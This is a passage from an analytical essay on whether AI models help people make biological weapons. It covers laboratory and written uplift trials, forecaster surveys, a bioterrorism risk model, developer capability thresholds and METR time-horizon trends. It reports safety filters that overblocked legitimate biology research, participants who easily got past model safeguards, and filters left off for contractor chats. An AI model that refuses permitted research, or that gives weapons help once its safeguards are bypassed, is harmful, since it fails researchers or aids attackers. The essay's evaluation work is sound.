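Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and Parry and colleagues describe the new range of estimates as notably narrower.

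The trial can't be credited with all of this change. If it could, it would be the best evidence so far that Belfield's proposal can work. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, and people who find they are far from the group often move towards it regardless of the evidence, as one of Rosenberg's sceptics did. Twelve people had also dropped out. This can't explain the fall in the median, since both figures come from the 65 people who answered twice, but it may explain part of the narrowing. The earlier range seems to include all 77 people, and it would shrink if those who left had unusually high or low estimates. A second group that saw the other forecasts but not the trial result would have shown how much each contributed.

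The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change for such a surprising result. By Bayes' rule, this corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds. One reason the change was small is that the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and a trial with beginners provides little evidence about leaks from professional laboratories. The forecasters also changed their minds much more about whether novices could make a virus than about whether there would be an outbreak, since an attack requires much more than a virus.

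Forecasters' accuracy on the trial was also only weakly related to their views on the risk. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the median risk estimate was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. Knowing who had predicted the trial best was therefore of little help in deciding which camp to believe about outbreaks.

The institute also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, produced a different result.

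| Imagined result of a later trial | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% of participants succeed | 0.3% |
| 25% succeed with AI, 5% with the internet only | 0.7% |
| 50% succeed | 1.3% |

On these figures, a tenfold rise in novices' success would roughly quadruple the risk. The last row is also close to the 1.25% risk that the earlier panel forecast if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. Two panels with different members thus broadly agree about the risk if success became widespread, though they agree less about the risk today.

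The table can also be used to check whether forecasters change their estimates as they say they will. They expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, but only 5.2% did. According to the table, a difference of about that size should change their risk estimate by a factor of a little over two. Their estimate fell by a factor of 1.5, which is in the right direction and not far off. This reaction to the laboratory trial was much more consistent with their stated views than experts' apparent lack of reaction to o3's score, possibly because a trial with people, cells and a pass mark leaves less room to argue about what the result means.

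### Tests on paper

Evidence from written tasks points the other way. Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

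On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22% for experts. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the other three test sets with expert scores. Most participants with AI (89.6%) gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The study had few participants for its number of test problems. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Participants necessarily knew whether they had AI. But the difference from the laboratory trial is probably too large to be due to chance. When converted from a ratio of odds to a ratio of success rates, this study's interval runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps the laboratory trial's 0.74 to 2.62.

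Other trials, also on paper, have tested experts. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, where 1 was a perfect score, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully viable. An expert gains less than a novice by this measure, but starts from a higher level and has the skills to carry out more of the plan. A modest gain for an expert could therefore matter more than a large one for someone without basic laboratory skills.

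### Why the laboratory results were lower

One explanation is that the difficult part of biology is manual skill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn their craft as plumbers and surgeons do, by watching experienced people and failing many times. Even moving a liquid between containers depends on the liquid's thickness, the speed of the hand and the temperature of the room, and students sometimes try more than 50 times before they succeed. AI cannot replace this practice, and the instructions it can provide have been available for decades.

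The trial supports this only in part. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to do something. But more than half of the internet group grew human cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on unwritten skills. About four in five people in each group passed the liquid-handling task. The novices did much worse at assembling DNA, which is partly a puzzle solved at a computer.

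Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to find out why. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) focus on one step of that task, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

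| People in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original count, 12 out of 56, made it look as if only 21% had managed the manual work. The models had often given wrong advice at a step that needed no manual skill, so people's lack of manual experience was only part of the problem.

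If everyone who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA, twice as many as actually did. That estimate is probably too high, because participants who spotted the right plan despite bad advice were likely more able than the others. SecureBio also builds tests of dangerous biology skills and has argued that unwritten knowledge is less of a barrier than people think. Still, the notebooks are direct evidence of what people did, and Hong and colleagues had themselves noticed that the models often got DNA sequences wrong.

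Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might catch the mistake, but a novice orders the wrong materials and finds out days later. A written benchmark largely hides this problem, because an expert has already worked out what to ask, described the situation in the right terms and included the relevant details.

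In the paper study, the models scored higher alone on many of the tasks than novices did with their help. In a test of molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices were evidently asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. In the laboratory, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model.

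Zhang and colleagues found one exception, a long virology exercise in which participants with AI did slightly worse than those without it (53% versus 58%). All participants had been given the key research paper, and the researchers suspect that AI normally helps by finding the right source, which nobody needed here. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

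The two studies also count success differently. Each written question is scored separately, while the main measure in the laboratory study required a participant to succeed at all three tasks. Only nine of the 153 participants did so, and with so few successes, a moderate advantage at each task may not show up in that measure.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Anyone who hasn't used AI in a laboratory, including an expert who has seen only benchmark scores, may overestimate its usefulness there as the second group did.

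### Newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to an account by one of the people who ran it (METR, 2026). Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit, but as of November 2026 they still described such a trial as future work.

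Other tests of newer models leave out the human participants. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median human expert on three computer tasks related to making viruses. One task was to program a liquid-handling robot. If such robots become cheap and common, a novice might not need manual skill, although someone would still have to set up the robot and notice when an experiment had failed.

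Current models still struggle to judge what to do after an experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. Those scores may be too low, because a different choice could also have been reasonable. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint but a novice probably could not, so the gap between what experts and novices get out of a model may be growing.

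OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because many existing benchmarks use images chosen for scientific papers, while real laboratories produce ambiguous images, conflicting observations and failed experiments. Tests like this should predict usefulness in the laboratory better than the older ones did, but only another trial with people can confirm that they do.

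METR argues for running such trials about every six months, to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker benchmarks correctly. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to organise, while companies usually leave only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known biology benchmark. A trial with expert participants would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no simple pass mark for original research.

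After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had previously been too optimistic about AI in the laboratory and may have overcorrected, especially since they made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from mistakes that newer models avoid.

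A trial of the same size would be too small to show whether the forecast for 2030 was right. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% requires about 500 people in each group, nearly seven times as many as Active Site had. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect the result that would worry forecasters, 25% with AI against 5% without, which requires fewer than 50 people in each group. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step measure of how far each person got would make smaller improvements easier to detect, as long as the next team commits to it before the trial starts.

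## From a test score to an estimate of risk

A larger trial might find that AI enables ten more science graduates in every hundred to make a virus as complex as influenza. Two people could accept that result, and their estimates of the risk could still differ by a factor of ten. One might think that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, and that the police or DNA suppliers would stop most of those who tried. The other might expect more attempts and weaker defences. The trial could not resolve this disagreement, because it would measure only what people can do in a laboratory.

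*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, estimates the missing quantities. It considers one threat, in which a single person or very small group releases a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It leaves out states and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so it does not estimate the total risk from biological weapons.

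### Six inputs

The calculation is a chain of multiplications:

epidemics per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance that a release becomes an epidemic

expected deaths per year = epidemics per year × deaths per epidemic

"Operational success" covers everything outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for biologists with a laboratory PhD, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, and everyone else with enough money to try.

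| Input | PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | A forecasting survey, an earlier expert assessment, error rates in other technical work |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% | Past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, other terrorist plots, even heists |
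| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Historical cases, presidential assassination attempts, the survey |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Published risk analysis and private talks with experts |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Records of natural epidemics |

Righetti's table labels operational success as the share of people who would be caught, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.

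The evidence is much better for some inputs than for others. Governments count academic degrees, but nobody has a direct measure of intent. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey that also asked about the Virology Capabilities Test, participants' answers about laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude.

For the PhDs, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, there would be 0.006 attacks a year, or one every 166 years. The other two groups add about 0.002 attacks a year. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.16%. Righetti reports 0.15%, the middle result of 100,000 simulations that vary every input within its plausible range. The PhDs account for about three quarters of this risk, although science graduates outnumber them by more than 130 to 1.

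Righetti puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year, but 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750. The figures probably differ because a few enormous epidemics raise the average of 2.5 million but have little effect on the median simulation. If so, 2,000 may be too low as an average.

### A rise of ten percentage points

Righetti then supposes that AI raises science graduates' success rate in the laboratory from 1% to 11%. The annual risk of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion at the value of a life that the US government uses in cost-benefit analysis. In nearly every year nobody would die, because the expected deaths are an average that reflects a small chance of a disaster that kills millions.

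The ten-point rise causes only part of this increase. Righetti also assumes that AI helps the other two groups in the laboratory, and that graduates and others become twice as likely to try once they know their chances have improved. The scenario includes AI that can draw up a satisfactory attack plan, but operational success stays the same because the people who newly succeed in the laboratory would be less capable on average. The table adds these changes one at a time, using the central estimates instead of simulations.

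| Change | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Others' success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The effect that a trial with graduates could measure triples the risk and accounts for about a third of the total increase, though adding the effects in a different order would divide the increase somewhat differently. The tripling roughly matches the estimate of forecasters in the biology studies, who thought that a tenfold rise in novices' success would quadruple the risk of an outbreak.

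### How far intent moves the answer

Intent is probably the most contested input. Righetti's historical cases suggest that about 0.01 in a million science graduates would try each year, and the record of attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests 0.1. Some forecasters in the survey gave figures as high as 100, though Righetti suspects they misunderstood the question. Public records may also miss most attempts. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some experts told Righetti there were more than ten a year.

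Righetti settles on 0.03 in a million, with a plausible range that extends tenfold in each direction. Applying the same range to the AI scenario, and changing nothing else, gives these results:

| Graduates who would try, per million a year | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.5% |
| 0.06 (Righetti's assumption with AI) | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | 7% |

By comparison, if the trial had found a rise of 20 points instead of 10, the risk would be 1.8%. Even a result that surprising would therefore change the estimate less than the existing disagreement about intent does. No test of a model can resolve that disagreement, though intelligence agencies may know more about intent than they publish.

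The inputs also amplify each other. Righetti finds that, without AI's other effects, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their intent rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and of expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates first, so their numbers are weaker support for those estimates than they seem. Some of the reviewers' individual ranges did not overlap. GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the reviewers' 0.1% and 0.6% as the report's main result, so readers may come across either these figures or Righetti's.

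The calculation is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling the size of the risk. Two people who enter their own numbers can see where they differ. Another trial would help if they differ about laboratory skill, but not if they differ about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

### Marginal risk

By Righetti's figures, 0.15 percentage points of the risk would exist without AI. The other 0.9 points are the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that posed by existing tools.

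CSIS illustrates this by adding a gate to its picture of an attacker's ladder. The gate marks the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height shows how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The key measure is how far the ladder still falls short of the gate after AI has added its rungs. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment brings an ordinary person little closer to a bomb, because that person still has no centrifuges or uranium, but the explanation might be all that a state with both still needs.

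A model's marginal risk depends heavily on which existing tools it is compared with. If five generations of models each raise graduates' laboratory success rate by two percentage points, each adds only about 0.06 percentage points to the annual risk in Righetti's calculation. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could call all five releases safe, even though together they would triple the risk. Comparing each model with the internet alone, as the Active Site trial did, avoids this problem.

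Society's defences also affect the distance to the gate. If better screening of DNA orders and better policing halved the chance of operational success, they would halve the risk with or without AI. But these measures would prevent about seven times as many epidemics in the AI scenario as without AI, because the risk is higher there. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* for investing in defences outside the model. CSIS reports that an update to the American framework for screening DNA orders, due in August 2025, is still unfinished.

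### Agreeing on action instead

People who disagree about the risk may still agree on how to respond to a test result. They can set capability thresholds, which specify in advance which ability will trigger which safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments, and the company has had a policy of this kind since September 2023. Sceptics can accept such a commitment because they expect no model to reach the threshold soon, so the promise would require little of them, while people who are worried can accept it because they expect a model to reach the threshold.

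They disagree again when they decide where to put the threshold. In Righetti's calculation, a ten-point rise in graduates' laboratory success adds about 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk if nothing else changes. Someone who expects ten times as many graduates to try would get the same added risk from a one-point rise, while someone who expects a tenth as many would get it only if nearly every graduate could make the virus. They can still agree if the safeguard is a small enough burden for the sceptic to accept it early.

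Ziosi and colleagues find that safety practices for frontier AI often do not match established risk management, in which an organization decides how much risk is acceptable and then reduces the risk to that level. A capability threshold does not specify an acceptable level of risk. This makes thresholds easier to agree on, but nobody can tell from the threshold whether a safeguard is too weak or stronger than necessary.

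Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in 2026. According to its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had come to the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

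The main safeguard at the lower level is a set of filters that block dangerous questions and answers, but they also block legitimate research. In August Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because so many of the blocked requests were harmless (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the ban on work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the newer filters are just as robust. If so, much of the original disruption to legitimate research was avoidable, and sceptics should find the commitment easier to accept.

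### When nobody can rule a capability out

An inconclusive test does not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with modest resources make biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for a similar reason.

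A developer can do this without believing that the model probably has the ability. It only has to think that a missed danger would cost much more than an unnecessary safeguard:

add the safeguard if: chance that the model has the ability > cost of the safeguard ÷ harm it would prevent

If the harm from an ability would be 20 times the cost of the safeguard against it, the safeguard is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 5%. If that chance is initially put at 50%, and the model fails a test that detects the ability 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 9%, so the safeguard should stay. The test would have to detect the ability about 95% of the time before a failure justified removing the safeguard.

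Anthropic's wording in June reflected this reasoning. The company said it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic was less cautious about the higher threshold, CB-2. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A company that had to rule out the ability with confidence would probably have treated CB-2 as crossed too. The formula could justify Anthropic's decision, since a more expensive safeguard is worthwhile only at a higher probability. But nobody else can check this unless Anthropic states the probability and the cost.

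Precaution also does little to persuade outsiders. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would create more consensus about AI risks, and admitted in February 2026 that this mostly had not happened. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and says its uncertainty makes a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. This is a serious problem for Belfield's proposal, because a government that doubts the danger learns little from a company's decision to guard against an ability it cannot rule out.

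### Objections to thresholds

Critics complain that the thresholds are vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2 but asks what result would have shown that it had. In one exercise, teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that repeating the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. No team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The numbers are rising, but Anthropic has not said what values would meet the threshold, and thezvi doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, adds that Anthropic's conclusion depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

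Thresholds can be more precise. Righetti's version requires a trial in which the share of science graduates who make an influenza virus within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI. It also requires a panel to give AI-assisted attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. But trials like this are slow, and a model that raised success by nine points would not meet the threshold. Anthropic says the science of evaluation cannot yet give decisive results. That is a good reason for a vague threshold, but it doesn't help anyone trying to hold the company to it.

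Another objection is that developers, who have to pay for the safeguards, set the thresholds themselves and decide whether they have crossed them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. Anthropic has answered the general objection by saying that its policy did force it to build stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but as Anthropic describes them, these rules do not set the thresholds.

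A promised safeguard can also fail. Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone therefore has to check the safeguards as well as the test results.

Developers can also change a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy since 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. The May version changed the threshold for new biological weapons from a model that could "significantly help" to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new threshold would better track the threat it was concerned about. But weeks later it wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the old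 threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the new wording ignores every way a model could help other than replacing experts.

Some revision is necessary, because language models were essentially chatbots when Anthropic wrote its first policy, and thresholds fixed then would fit today's agents badly. Anthropic also publishes the changes, so outsiders can at least see and criticize them. It says it made the broader rewrite in February for a practical reason, because one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

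The timing of the revisions is harder to defend than their content. A threshold helps opponents agree because they accept it before they know which side the result will favour. Changing it shortly before a borderline model is released removes that advantage, whatever the motive. Developers could keep the advantage by judging each new model under both the old and the new wording for a while, and explaining any difference between the two conclusions.

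## What tests of today's models say about the next ones

Capability thresholds apply to models that developers have already trained. The scientific dispute is mostly about later models, so researchers have to reason about those from existing results. They do this in three ways, each of which rests on an assumption that no test of a current model can check.

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Extend a trend in test results | Whatever drove progress so far will continue, and the measured ability rises together with the dangerous one |
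| Watch for precursor abilities | A milder ability appears before the dangerous one, early enough to act on |
| Ask forecasters | People who know the field, or who predicted other things well, can judge what comes next |

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the best-known trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than humans do. AISI also uses the time horizon for its cyber tasks.

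METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)<sup>b</sup>)

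A model has a 50% chance of completing a task exactly as long as its 50% horizon. The number b describes how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which implies that b was about 0.8. These figures are averages across tasks, and GPT-5's results varied widely even among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

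Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists estimates for older models, the first five in this table.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more |
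| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The recent figures are much less certain than the older ones. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The human baselines for long tasks were also weak. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January update, used measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimates for the rest. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

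*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the test in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. The figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Faisal also gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase a year. METR's original estimate was seven months, or a little more than threefold a year.

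### How the doubling time moves a date

Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

time to reach a level = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(level ÷ present horizon)

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released it in early September 2026, the horizon would have to double about 2.1 times to reach a working month (167 hours) and about 5.6 times to reach a working year (2,000 hours).

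| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4.3 months (January 2026 estimate, for models since 2023) | May 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months (March 2025 estimate) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

Changing the doubling time by three weeks moves the later date by four months, and going back to METR's original estimate moves it by 19 months. An error in the starting level matters less. If Astra's true horizon is only 20 hours, every date in the first row comes one doubling, or 3.6 months, later, however far ahead the forecast goes.

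### What the critics say about the trend

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He is right that a stricter standard gives much shorter horizons. GPT-5's horizon would fall from 137 minutes at 50% success to about four minutes at 95%, if its fitted curve held that far. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. It expects the same of horizons at higher success rates, though it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately. Since 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, at the current pace models should reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about eight months after they reach 50%.

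Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we learn almost nothing from the measure, because METR tested models on contrived tasks and timed a small, biased sample of people. Mistakes on the tasks are rarely penalized, and none of the tasks involve working with other agents. METR admits most of this, saying that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. The people it timed were also new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often need much less time. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

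Most of these faults affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

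Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is more damaging because it also concerns growth. OpenAI and Google have published AI success rates on real tasks from their own staff. Naam estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months, which would be tolerable if it stayed constant. But Naam finds that the length of tasks that models could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies.

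Part of the gap could arise because staff who trust a better model may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would make its success rate understate its progress. Nobody has shown how large this effect is, and other tests of practical work found a level of performance consistent with Naam's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

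Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no chart can show how fast AI is improving, because no scale of ability has equal steps. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 20-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks. This rules out claims about general intelligence, but evaluators can still ask when models will complete a specific kind of attack, as long as the test tasks resemble that attack.

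METR's software trend is a better guide to hacking than to most other dangers. An attack either works or fails, a program can often check which, and developers can train models by rewarding success. The trend is steepest on tasks with these features. Causing an epidemic, or deceiving a model's own developers for a long time, requires judgement when feedback is slow or ambiguous, so the trend is a poor guide to when AI could do either.

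### Precursor abilities

Developers' safety frameworks depend on tests for milder abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. If a model lacks them, the developer assumes it can keep scaling up for a while before testing again. The result becomes less reliable as development continues, and the next test must come before the period it covers ends. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework planned for such a "safety buffer".

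Barnett and Thiergart object that the method assumes measurable precursors exist and evaluators will find them in time, and that nobody has established either. The gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that both appear between two tests. They may also appear together if a third factor, such as better reasoning, produces both. Scheduling tests by computing power alone does not help, because a better algorithm or scaffold can make a model more capable without a larger training run.

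A buffer also shrinks in calendar time when progress speeds up. Suppose a dangerous attack requires tasks four times as long as the task that serves as a warning. Models' time horizon would have to double twice to get from one to the other, which takes 14 months at METR's original pace but about seven at the latest pace. A single release can use up half of that buffer. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

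Results from later models partly support the objection. In cybersecurity, the abilities appeared in the expected order, from puzzles to whole simulated attacks to break-ins at real companies. But only seven months before the break-ins, AISI reported that models mostly failed beyond the easiest early stages of one of its ranges. Even with these warning signs, AISI did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

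In biology, by contrast, o3's score on the written virology test looked like a precursor to models helping novices make a virus, but the laboratory trial a few months later found no detectable benefit. The score may still prove to be an early warning, but so far it has not shown when models would provide that help.

The supposed precursor to AI that improves itself has only just appeared. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement, the level below "Critical". OpenAI's statement covers only models released to outsiders, so an internal model could have met the threshold sooner. Nobody knows whether the time from High to Critical will be a few months, as in cybersecurity, or much longer, as in biology. Evaluators can learn the lead time for a given danger only after that danger has arrived once, and for the worst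 dangers that is too late.

### How past forecasts turned out

Human forecasters can weigh evidence that a single trend leaves out, but Sarma and colleagues note that few AI forecasts have known outcomes yet. They also describe long-range forecasts as unstable. Between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, moved 48 years closer but was still 2116.

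Near-term forecasts are easier to check. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared predictions from its 2022 tournament with what had happened since. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated scores on standard benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off.

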